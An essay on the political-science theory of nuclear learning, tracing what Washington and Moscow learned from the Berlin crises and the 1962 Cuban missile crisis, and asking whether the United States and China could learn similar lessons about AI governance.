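# Nuclear learning: what Washington and Moscow learned from Cold War crises, and whether AI rivals can do the same

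## What nuclear learning means and why it is applied to AI

In political science, nuclear learning is a change in beliefs about nuclear weapons that comes from experience or study and alters how leaders or governments act. Scholars apply the term mostly to the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1948 to 1962 the two governments confronted each other repeatedly, mostly over Berlin and finally over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 1963 they set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. By the end of 1972 they had added agreements on nuclear accidents, naval encounters, the spread of nuclear weapons and the number of their long-range missiles. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, the crises and near misses of the early Cold War spurred these efforts.

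The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that many researchers think could do harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Whether these rivals could form habits like those of Washington and Moscow, and do so faster, depends on what the Cold War governments learned and what it took for them to learn it.

### The weapons and the two rivals

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. In 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Nye (2011) recounts in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union ended that monopoly by testing its own bomb in August 1949.

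Both countries went on to build hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Americans tested theirs in 1952, and Soviet tests followed in 1953 and 1955. Nye gives more weight to miniaturisation than to the size of the explosions. Engineers could now fit enormous destructive power into the nose of an intercontinental missile, which cut the time for a response to less than an hour. By the later 1960s each side could destroy the other even if the other struck first, which is known as mutual vulnerability. Nye argues that "mutual assured destruction" turned out to be "a fact, not a policy", though many American politicians and strategists attacked it as an immoral and dangerous strategy.

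However, a fact of this kind can be true for years before anyone acts on it, and the theory of nuclear learning is about that delay.

### Where Nye looked for learning

The theory's founding text is Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). Most scholars at the time explained US-Soviet relations through realist theory, in which states respond to the distribution of power and their beliefs count for little. Nye thought this explanation was incomplete. No general set of rules governed the rivalry, but the two governments did observe limits in parts of it, and Nye asked how far learning explained those limits. The article covers five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their proliferation (spread to other countries), the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces, which were meant to prevent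 an attack by threatening retaliation. Nye found learning in all five, but to different degrees. The 2011 article revisits these areas and helps to show how much the degree of learning varied.

The two governments agreed most about how destructive nuclear weapons were. Both learned this from weapons tests and modelling, particularly after the hydrogen bomb. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet party leader and learned the facts, he could not sleep for several days. He could sleep again once he "became convinced that we could never possibly use these weapons." Winston Churchill had reached a similar view by 1955. Nye stresses that the two sides learned this separately. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare until 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

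Khrushchev's case also shows that believing nuclear weapons are unusable may not make a leader cautious. He lost sleep over nuclear weapons in 1953, yet over the next nine years he threatened the Western position in Berlin and sent missiles to Cuba. A leader who is certain that nobody can use the weapons may well conclude that it is safe to threaten to use them.

As false alarms and accidents accumulated on both sides, Washington and Moscow came to worry that they could lose control and that a crisis could escalate without either side choosing it. They responded with the hotline and, in the early 1970s, with agreements on accidents and on incidents at sea.

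Washington and Moscow at first believed that countries buying their civilian nuclear technology would use it only for peaceful purposes. In a 1987 interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Nye described this as the hope behind Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower administration's programme for exporting the technology. Both governments gradually stopped believing this. They began to cooperate on limiting proliferation in the mid-1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Agreement was easier because the treaty's main restraints fell on third countries.

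The arms race was harder to agree on. Both governments came to see it as expensive and volatile, but they reached no agreement until the 1970s, and Nye rates the resulting SALT agreements as of limited value in controlling the number of weapons. The last area, force structure, is the only one of the five missing from Nye's 2011 list of beliefs that the two governments came to share. The 1987 article does mention one small lesson in this area. After watching the Soviets keep their rail-mobile missiles in garrison, the US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to do the same.

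Nye acknowledges that some writers, such as Colin Gray, doubted that Moscow had learned much at all. The Soviet military was itself divided. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. A lieutenant colonel named Rybkin objected that ruling out victory in advance would lead to fatalism and "moral disarmament".

Timing matters most for any comparison with AI. Nye holds that the two governments' beliefs converged first and that formal cooperation followed after more than two decades. This slightly overstates the delay, since the hotline and the test ban came eighteen years after Hiroshima and only fourteen years after the Soviet Union first tested its own bomb. In an interview with The CyberWire, Nye said that, judging by the nuclear example, states take about twenty years to adjust to a disruptive technology,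 but a single case can't establish a general rate with much confidence. The learning was also uneven, or "lumpy", as Nye calls it. Much of it came from the Berlin and Cuban crises, though repeated dealings and informal meetings of scientists also contributed.

### What counts as learning

Simple learning means finding better ways to reach an unchanged goal. With the Air Force's rail-mobile missiles, for example, the basing changed, but the goal was still a force that could survive an attack. Complex learning changes the goal itself. For example, a government that once aimed to win a crisis may now aim first to keep it from becoming a war. The distinction is similar to the one Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew between single-loop and double-loop learning in organisations.

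Simple and complex learning can conflict. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, give the example of Pakistan's short-range battlefield nuclear weapons. These may be correct simple learning because they address a tactical problem, but they may also be a mistake for stability between India and Pakistan because they can make each side more insecure. Complex learning is also harder for a government. Peter Lavoy, whose remarks Khan and Jacobs report, said it requires leaders who challenge fundamental assumptions and organisations that turn the new thinking into routine and keep rewarding people who question it.

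Jeffrey Knopf added a distinction between factual and inferential learning. He first made the argument in a 2012 article on the concept of nuclear learning and restates it in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018). Knopf argues that leaders have to learn what nuclear weapons do and come to believe that certain actions are therefore too risky to take. He is responding to the view, made famous by Kenneth Waltz, that the weapons are so obviously destructive that they make any leader who has them cautious. Factual learning is knowledge of the weapons' physical effects. Inferential learning is the step from those effects to a policy, and people reach different policies. Some infer that governments must abolish the weapons. Others want forces and doctrines that give neither side a reason to strike first, and still others see an advantage in superiority or in the ability to fight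 a nuclear war.

People in Washington were still having this argument after thirty years of shared facts. In 1976 the Committee on the Present Danger, whose members included the veteran official Paul Nitze, warned of American weakness while the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. France and China built their strategies on the idea that a much smaller force is enough if it can retaliate.

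Knopf's argument implies that the stability Waltz expects is likely only if leaders in all the relevant states draw similar inferences and put stability first. This is shared learning, in which both rivals reach compatible conclusions and each knows that the other has. Even with shared learning, accidents and miscalculation can undermine stability. One-sided learning could be dangerous. If one government concludes that it must always defuse a crisis and its rival concludes that pressure works, the rival has a strong reason to press harder next time.

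### Whose learning, and is it an improvement?

Khan and Jacobs acknowledge that the literature has no settled answer to the question "Who learns?" An individual can learn and then leave office, so a government learns only if somebody writes the lesson into standing procedures. Different parts of a government may also learn different lessons. Whatever presidents had learned by 1957 about the dangers of striking first, General Curtis LeMay, who was in charge of the bombers at Strategic Air Command, had drawn his own conclusions. That year he told Robert Sprague, who was investigating the vulnerability of US nuclear forces for a civilian committee, that if he saw the Soviets massing their aircraft for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. When Sprague protested that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, in Nye's account, "I don't care. It's my policy."

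Bad news may also fail to reach leaders. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) cites Lloyd Etheredge's finding that the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched 1961 invasion of Cuba, partly because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk.

Scholars disagree about whether "learning" should refer only to improvement. Etheredge defined it in terms of accuracy and effectiveness, so a government that draws a false lesson has not learned. Levy prefers a neutral definition that includes wrong lessons, which deserve study because they also change policy. American and British leaders invoked the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 attempt to appease Hitler, in Korea, Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, and one lesson is unlikely to have fitted all five. The neutral definition is safer for nuclear history because a government can come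 out of a crisis more cautious or convinced that brinkmanship works. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the shared risk of war to make the other side give way.

Levy also warns that a government's change of policy after a crisis does not prove that its leaders learned. If the government merely responds to each new fact about its situation as any government would, its circumstances explain its conduct, and its leaders' thinking adds nothing to the explanation. Levy groups this with structural adjustment, or adaptation. To show learning, a historian has to show that the leaders' interpretation of events affected the policy.

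A change of leader causes similar confusion, and Gorbachev is the standard test case. Soviet foreign policy shifted sharply after 1985. Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, finds that neither the Soviet Union's declining power nor the rise of a younger generation accounts for the direction and scope of the change. Stein argues that Gorbachev held few fixed views on security and formed new ones by trial and error, learning from failure. This is a good argument that Gorbachev himself learned, but we can infer much less from it about the officials around him.

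For a history of arms control, Krepon interviewed several generations of people who worked in the field. Krepon reports in *Nuclear Learning* that few of the people in that history ever changed their views. Nitze was one of the exceptions. But each period of anxiety drew in new people, and teachers and colleagues passed their lessons on. If that is typical, governments may learn largely by replacing their staff, which is slow.

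### Five questions for each crisis

These difficulties suggest what to ask of any crisis that supposedly taught the two sides something.

1. What did the leaders believe beforehand? Without evidence of the earlier belief, nobody can show that it changed.
2. What frightened or surprised them? If nothing did, new circumstances may explain the new policy better.
3. What changed afterwards? Speeches are weak evidence, while altered orders, procedures and spending are stronger.
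4. Did both sides change? Two governments can take opposite lessons from one event.
5. Did the change last, especially once the people who had lived through the crisis were gone?

Even with good answers to all five questions, one could still object that the two governments were simply lucky. The answers also wouldn't show how much of the learning came from fear, which the political scientist Michael Cohen credits for much of nuclear-armed leaders' caution.

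### From nuclear weapons to AI

Nye had applied the idea to conflict in cyberspace in the 2011 article, before AI researchers took an interest in it. He estimated that strategic thinking about cyberspace was chronologically at the equivalent of 1960 in the nuclear era, but conceptually closer to 1950. He acknowledged that the comparison fits poorly in some ways. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while an intruder's code can go unnoticed in a network for a long time. Private firms own most of the internet, and no cyberattack could match the destruction of a major nuclear war. Nye based the comparison on how governments come to terms with a technology they do not yet understand. Nuclear strategists had no experience of nuclear war to draw on either, as Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, pointed out when he told a general in an argument over war plans that they had both fought the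 same number of nuclear wars.

Nuclear comparisons now appear regularly in writing on AI governance, the rules and institutions for controlling AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for works that draw recommendations about AI from a nuclear case or theory, and found 43. The count excludes works that mention the bomb only in passing. This is a small literature, and the count does not measure its share of all AI governance writing. The 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

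Many papers that compare AI with nuclear weapons borrow a specific institution or doctrine. Several consider an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, but most of these stress that it would fit badly because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters each power from seeking dominance. Hatz argues that such comparisons are useful even where they break down, because they supply concepts and show what is unlikely to work. They also make bold proposals easier to discuss, Hatz argues, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously.

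None of the four groups is about how rivals' beliefs change from one crisis to the next, yet the instruments depended on such changes. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and each saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Other authors in the review point out that there is no consensus on AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. In Knopf's terms, the factual learning is still in dispute, so rivals must either wait for it to be settled or draw inferences without it.

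Managers of ordinary organisations can learn from small failures, and some theorists recommend a deliberate "strategy of small losses". Levy doubts that statesmen facing threats to national security can learn this way. They need crises that are frightening enough to change behaviour but mild enough to leave both sides able to act on the lesson. Washington and Moscow had several such crises in the fourteen years between the first Soviet bomb and the hotline. Under some forecasts of AI progress, the United States and China will have much less time.

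## Berlin, 1948 to 1961: testing limits over a divided city

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin. The city lay about 110 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany, which became East Germany in 1949. Everything the three western sectors needed had to cross that territory, so the Soviets could restrict West Berlin's supplies whenever they liked. The western garrisons could not have stopped them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the Pentagon, told the broadcaster WGBH that the garrisons had roughly seven thousand American troops and five or six thousand British and French. *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (Trauschweizer, 2006) recounts that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, said in 1961 that Berlin was indefensible. Reinforcements would not have changed this. According to *Threading the Needle*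 (2025), Khrushchev told the American envoy John McCloy that he would answer one new division in Germany with two, and would send 150 to 200 if he had to.

West Berlin was protected mainly by the chance that a fight there would spread. An attack on the garrisons would kill American soldiers, and Washington might then feel bound to widen the war and eventually use nuclear weapons. That threat was believable against an invasion but not against a border guard asking for a passport, so Moscow could press in steps too small to justify a war. But the West could not easily give way. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state advising Kennedy, argued in *Report by Dean Acheson* that the Soviet campaign threatened America's whole position in the world, which mattered more than the fate of one city.

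### The blockade and the airlift

In June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, first called for a military response, then urged supplying the city by air instead. The airlift left Moscow to decide whether to escalate, because closing the three air corridors the four powers had agreed on in 1945 would have meant shooting down unarmed planes. The Soviets did not do this, and they lifted the blockade in May 1949.

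The American monopoly on the bomb did not prevent the blockade, though it may have helped limit it. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, argued in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* that the blockade and the later Berlin probes showed that the Soviets were reluctant to push too hard. This is a fair reading of Soviet conduct, but a country without the bomb had reason to be careful in 1948 whether or not it had learned anything.

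The two sides drew lessons that did not match. Hannes Adomeit, a West German scholar of Soviet crisis behaviour, found no evidence that Moscow ever considered repeating the blockade, yet a repeat was the main contingency for which the West prepared. Adomeit was speaking at one of a series of Harvard meetings held in 1988 and 1989, where scholars questioned veterans of the crises and people close to the Soviet leaders. Gould (2003) published the transcripts in *Living in the Question?*

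### Khrushchev's first deadline

Berlin had no major crisis for almost ten years after the blockade, although the Soviets repeatedly harassed Western traffic (George and Smoke 1974, *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*). Then in November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to end their occupation, or he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany, a state they did not recognise. Western convoys would then have had to accept East German authority or force their way through.

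Khrushchev's motives are still disputed. Fyodor Burlatsky, who had travelled abroad with him as a party official, told the Harvard group that the 1956 uprising in Hungary had left Khrushchev anxious to stabilise Eastern Europe. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thought his real worry was that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. Adomeit objected that the 1959 negotiating record hardly mentions that issue. Sergo Mikoyan, whose father Anastas sat in the Soviet leadership, replied that the fear was genuine and lasted until perhaps 1962.

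The Western governments answered that they would stay in Berlin. In May 1959 the Soviet Union withdrew the deadline and joined a foreign ministers' conference. The conference settled nothing, but according to a CIA account it led to Khrushchev's visit to Eisenhower at Camp David that September. Mikoyan recalled that people in Moscow understood as early as December 1958 that they had lost. Even so, the threat had done Khrushchev little harm, and he had gained a visit to the United States.

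Americans disagreed about what the episode meant. Eisenhower had relied on the threat of all-out nuclear war and thought it would very probably work. In Trachtenberg's view, he never treated Berlin as a real crisis. Kennedy's advisers concluded that this approach had signaled to Moscow that it could go ahead.

### From Vienna to the Wall

At their summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev gave Kennedy a new deadline, the end of the year. Trauschweizer writes that Kennedy left visibly shaken and that in July the administration decided to enlarge the army and reinforce Europe.

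Khrushchev also faced an emergency, because East Germans could still leave through Berlin. By the summer of 1961, almost 30,000 of the country's 17 million people were leaving each month. Adomeit believes Khrushchev acted from confidence in 1958 but from weakness by 1961. On 13 August, East German police closed the border between the Soviet and western sectors, and construction workers began to build the Wall.

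Washington had no plan for the Wall, because its planners had expected interference with Western access, which the Wall did not affect. Some officials, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, thought it might even relieve the pressure. Kennedy reportedly remarked that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war". To reassure West Berliners, he sent 1,500 more soldiers against the advice of his generals. He also made Clay, a hero of the airlift who had since retired, his personal representative in the city.

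### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

Clay wanted to prove that the Soviets, not the East Germans, were in charge in East Berlin. Without telling his superiors, he had a replica of the Wall built for American soldiers to practise tearing down, and Soviet intelligence found out.

Under occupation rules, American officials could enter East Berlin without showing papers. On 22 October East German guards stopped Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in Berlin, on his way to the opera. Armed American soldiers escorted him through. Guards turned back more Americans over the next three days, and on 25 October the US commander sent ten tanks to the Checkpoint Charlie crossing. Clay then asked Rusk to approve a raid into the Soviet sector that would knock down parts of the Wall on the way out. Rusk refused because he saw no national purpose in it.

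On 27 October, Soviet tanks drove up to the crossing just after the American tanks had left, and the Americans turned round. Both sides moved back and forth until, shortly after six in the evening according to the timeline in the Berlin Wall Foundation's *Theater of the Cold War*, ten tanks on each side stood facing each other. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the Soviets had mistakenly concluded that the Americans meant to break through the Wall. The mistake was understandable, because Clay had rehearsed doing that and had asked for permission to do it, and Kennedy had approved the use of tanks to demolish any barrier that closed the crossing.

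While Clay was on the telephone with Kennedy, an aide reported twenty more Soviet tanks on the way, which would match the total American number in Berlin. Clay took the exact match as a sign that the Soviets were well informed and wanted a way out. Kennedy told him that many of his advisers had lost their nerve but that he had not. The Atlantic Council instead says Kennedy was so unnerved that he sent his brother Robert to Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a press attaché in Washington, and also used a second channel through the American ambassador in Moscow. Both accounts could be true, since Kennedy had good reason to sound calm when speaking to Clay during the standoff.

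Kennedy asked Khrushchev through Bolshakov to remove his tanks within twenty-four hours. The Soviet tanks left first, on 28 October, and the American tanks followed. Khrushchev's son Sergei told the Harvard group that his father had ordered the withdrawal because he knew the Americans would never move first. The full terms are still uncertain, but the private channel let Khrushchev withdraw without facing a public demand to do so.

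### How dangerous was 1961?

Trauschweizer calls the stand-off the most dangerous moment of the Cold War in Europe, and Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, thought it more dangerous than people realised at the time. Rusk, however, dismissed it as "silly". Two former Soviet insiders were even less worried. Burlatsky said 98 or 99 per cent of Soviets believed the Americans would never use nuclear weapons to protect Berlin, and Sergei Khrushchev insisted that both sides had the situation under complete control.

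Much of this disagreement is about whether one means a deliberate war or an accidental one. There is little evidence that either leader would have chosen war over Berlin. An unplanned clash was more plausible. One American tank commander worried that a nervous soldier might fire, or that a driver might step on the accelerator by accident. Adomeit points to a crowd in West Berlin on 15 August that could have rushed the barbed wire. Garthoff told Burlatsky that Soviet confidence was what had worried Washington, because a government that sees no danger has no reason to hold back. The Soviet recollections are therefore good evidence of what Moscow believed, but weaker evidence of how much danger there was.

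### Did Khrushchev learn the wrong lesson?

Cohen, in *Fear and Loathing*, counts Khrushchev among the leaders of new nuclear powers who thought nuclear coercion was safe until they had felt the fear of a crisis. On this view, Khrushchev concluded from Berlin that nuclear threats carried little risk, and he acted on that belief in Cuba in 1962.

Several facts support this. Sergei Khrushchev said that his father, Nikita, learned from the 1956 Suez crisis, when he threatened Britain and France, that threatening force could put pressure on other leaders. In August 1961 Nikita Khrushchev warned of a war that would kill millions. The Wall went up five days later, and no Western soldier touched it. His memoirs describe the West as having swallowed a bitter pill, and Adomeit suspects he thought it might accept a few more setbacks.

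However, Khrushchev abandoned two deadlines, which he probably would not have done if he thought threats worked. He dropped the second on 17 October, ten days before the tanks met. Adomeit offers a narrower lesson, that threats had failed to push the Western armies out of Berlin but seemed to discourage the West from reversing a step already taken. This was roughly true of the Wall, which stood on ground the Soviets already controlled, but it would not be true of the missiles in Cuba.

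Fear could also have led him there. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior. An intelligence estimate that autumn had found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, according to The American Prospect (1994). Trachtenberg argues that Khrushchev must have found the 1961 crisis frightening and needed to correct the imbalance quickly. The evidence rules out neither explanation, and he may well have been both encouraged by the Wall and alarmed by the missile count. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis that tests rival explanations of Khrushchev's policy, finds that Cuba finally changed his beliefs.

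### From one large strike to a ladder of responses

The American war plan in force in 1961, SIOP-62, provided for a single attack with thousands of nuclear weapons on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, even if China stayed out of the war. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) traces how the White House looked for a smaller option. In early September Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's staff, proposed a limited surprise attack on the few Soviet long-range missiles, which he hoped would kill fewer people and give Moscow a reason to spare American cities. Kennedy asked the military whether it could leave out cities, or China, and how likely a false alarm was. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied in October that the existing plan was far better than anything before it. He promised more flexibility in the next plan, but that plan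 would also rely on massive use of nuclear weapons.

Planning for Berlin itself changed more. Pentagon officials wrote out so many Soviet moves and Western replies that someone named the result the "Horse Blanket". They cut it to a "Pony Blanket", and then to a few pages called "Poodle Blanket". Burr (2010), in *Why is "Poodle Blanket" Classified?*, sets out its four stages:

1. Small probes to test whether the Soviets really meant to block access.
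2. Embargoes, naval harassment and other pressure short of combat, while NATO built up its forces.
3. Non-nuclear fighting, including attacks into East Germany by whole divisions.
4. Nuclear weapons, from selected strikes to general war.

In an October 1961 letter, Kennedy told Norstad that he cared as much about non-nuclear forces as about making the nuclear deterrent more credible. He thought the two were connected because the Soviets would not believe that NATO would use nuclear weapons unless they saw that it was ready to fight at the earlier stages. The plan was still brinkmanship, but it included more points at which escalation could stop.

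Only part of this came from the crisis. Kennedy's team had arrived already convinced that Eisenhower had left them too few choices, and Berlin gave them the occasion to act on that belief. This counts as simple learning, since they were looking for better ways to hold West Berlin. The allies were not persuaded, and in August 1962 they were still arguing with Washington over how early to use nuclear weapons.

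### Schelling's games

Schelling had watched RAND's war games and disliked that the organisers fixed the limits in advance. He thought the two sides in Korea had discovered the limits as they fought. He and Allen Ferguson, a RAND economist, spent the summer of 1961 building a Berlin game in which players could do anything, including use nuclear weapons.

Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, sponsored the game under the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". Nitze's *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961) lists Kissinger, Acheson and the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy among the proposed players. Schelling recalled that most of those who came were at about the rank of deputy assistant secretary, from the White House, State Department and Pentagon. The archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) dates the first game to 8–11 September and a second,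 at Camp David, to three weeks later.

A Red team of about four people made decisions for Moscow and a Blue team made them for Washington. Each read a scenario that opened with a military step in or around Berlin, then wrote down its next moves, the replies it expected and its answers to those replies. A control team combined the two papers, worked out what the situation would be hours or days later, added accidents or actions by other countries, and gave each side its own partial intelligence. After four rounds, the teams exchanged all their papers and compared what each had meant with what the other had understood.

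The organisers could not get the players to start a war, which Ferguson called the most striking result. The control team invented accidents and misunderstandings, but the players still de-escalated, although each side believed it was being very tough. Schelling had hoped to study how Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, would behave in a crisis, but the players never came close to using the bombers. The teams also constantly misread each other. Each carefully designed its actions as signals, but the other side missed much of their intended meaning.

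This may be weak evidence about how a real crisis would unfold. At Harvard in 1988 Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, complained that the Red team had played like Americans. Schelling answered that the team's play had shown how senior officials privately expected the Soviets to behave, whatever they said in speeches. That is useful evidence about the officials, but not about what Khrushchev would have done. Nitze's planning paper had cautioned that a single game could not predict outcomes or test policies.

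It is also unclear how much the bomb restrained the players. Schelling said that without nuclear weapons the games would probably have produced a war, but later in the same session he said that players would have feared a million deaths in a conventional war just as much. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of many Cold War games and found that players held back out of fear of retaliation, worry about reputation, and a belief that conventional weapons would work better.

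In a different game from the early 1960s, which bears directly on Poodle Blanket, American, British, French and German players tested a procedure that fixed in advance what the allies would do at each stage of a crisis. They had the same arguments as before, but now about which stage they were in.

Schelling never briefed anyone outside the games. He believed the players carried their impressions back to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, but could not show that those impressions influenced any decision.

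### The five questions, applied to Berlin

American beliefs before the crisis are well documented, but the Harvard group relied largely on recollections from almost thirty years later for Soviet beliefs, some from sons with reputations to protect. The two leaders also had different fears. Kennedy feared that nuclear war might be the only answer to a blocked road, while Khrushchev's most pressing worry was the collapse of East Germany.

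Some American conduct did change. Trauschweizer concludes that Kennedy learned from the tank standoff that he could confront the Soviets without automatic escalation. Clay wrote to Acheson that the West should seek the confrontation sooner rather than later, but Kennedy chose restraint. He settled for making Soviet officials show their papers too. When the Soviets announced closures of the air corridors for military exercises in February 1962, he refused Clay's request for fighter escorts. Clay resigned that spring.

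Khrushchev gave up his deadline and began a private correspondence with Kennedy, but he continued to use surprise. Within a year of the tanks leaving Checkpoint Charlie, Soviet missiles were in Cuba. The two governments had ended one confrontation through a personal contact but had agreed on no rules for the next, and they did not settle Berlin's status until 1971.

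## Cuba, 1962: the crisis that changed both governments

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Within ten months the two governments had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which makes Cuba the strongest case for nuclear learning. Officials on both sides also drew false or dangerous lessons from it.

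### From discovery to blockade

Historians still disagree about why Khrushchev sent the missiles. He may have wanted to make up for the shortage of long-range missiles that Gilpatric had exposed the autumn before. Khrushchev said he was defending Cuba, and American files on Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government, later made this easier to believe. Thomas Blanton recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* that after the first of these files came out in 1989, McNamara told a Moscow conference that if he had been a Cuban leader, he might have expected an American invasion.

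The planning was poor either way. According to the memoir extracts in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, the head of the Soviet Foreign Ministry's Latin American department told a colleague that there was no plan in case the operation failed. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, draws on newly released Soviet military papers and calls the deployment a gamble that needed improbably good luck.

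Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued over an air strike and a naval blockade. LeMay, by then the head of the Air Force, wanted the strike. Time reported that when Kennedy asked how the Soviets would react to an attack on Cuba, LeMay assured him that they would not react. LeMay thought a blockade would lead straight to war and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He was sure that Moscow would back down, and Khrushchev may have been just as sure that Washington would.

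Another general, Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, was more candid about the strike. He said at a White House briefing on 21 October that even hundreds of sorties would probably miss some of the known missiles. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor and that the Soviet response could lead to general nuclear war. The next day the president announced a blockade, which, like the airlift of 1948, left Moscow to decide whether to escalate.

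Strategic Air Command then moved to its highest state of alert short of war. By 24 October it had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to attack the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. At any moment, 65 of the bombers were in the air carrying nuclear weapons.

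Khrushchev pulled back almost at once. Blanton cites notes by a Kremlin aide, Vladimir Malin, that show Khrushchev ordering ships bound for Cuba to turn round. He also told his commanders on the island not to use nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive (2008), drawing on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, says the showdown at sea that Americans later remembered, in which the Soviet ships "blinked", never happened.

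### Two letters and a secret trade

On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, as Kennedy's advisers met to discuss this offer, they learned that Moscow radio was broadcasting a new proposal (History News Network's *October 27, 1962* reconstructs the meeting). Khrushchev now also wanted the Americans to remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Nobody in the room had a quick way to ask him which offer he meant.

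Kennedy was more willing than most of his advisers to trade the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs were urging an invasion. On the White House tapes, Kennedy remarks that if people later found out this trade could have got the missiles out of Cuba, "then you don't have a very good war". That evening he sent his brother to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to agree to the trade on condition that it stayed secret. In public, Washington would promise only not to invade Cuba.

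Kennedy may also have had a fallback. Rusk said in 1987 that he and the president had arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to stand by. If the private channel failed, Cordier would ask the UN secretary-general to propose the same trade publicly, and Kennedy could then accept it. This account rests on Rusk's memory twenty-five years later, though it fits what Kennedy said on the tapes.

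Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on the morning of 28 October. He had just received a letter from Castro predicting an invasion within a day and calling on the Soviets to fire their nuclear missiles if it came. "We were completely aghast," he told the Czechoslovak party leader, Antonín Novotný, on 30 October, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

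Khrushchev tried to confirm the Jupiter trade in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. He told Dobrynin that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career" (National Security Archive, *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, 2022). The US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963. Its leaders knew nothing of the deal, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

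### What the leaders did not control

Several things happened on 27 October that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 to collect radioactive samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and around noon, Washington time, he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and the Americans sent up two fighters with nuclear-armed missiles to bring him home. The Air Force was following the incident by listening to Soviet air defence communications, yet McNamara didn't learn of it until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after Maultsby crossed the border.

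Kennedy said "there is always some SOB who doesn't get the word" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2022). Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. In 1975, an Air Force general recalled that McNamara had run out of a meeting shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. There was no hotline in 1962, so recollections of the crisis can be unreliable.

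The same day, Soviet troops in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Only the commanding general had authority to order this, but Klein, in an article for the History channel's website, writes that nobody could find him and that Lieutenant General Stepan Grechko gave the order himself. Malinovsky (1962) afterwards told the commander, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, that he had been "too hasty". Washington could easily have mistaken the attack for a decision by Moscow to escalate.

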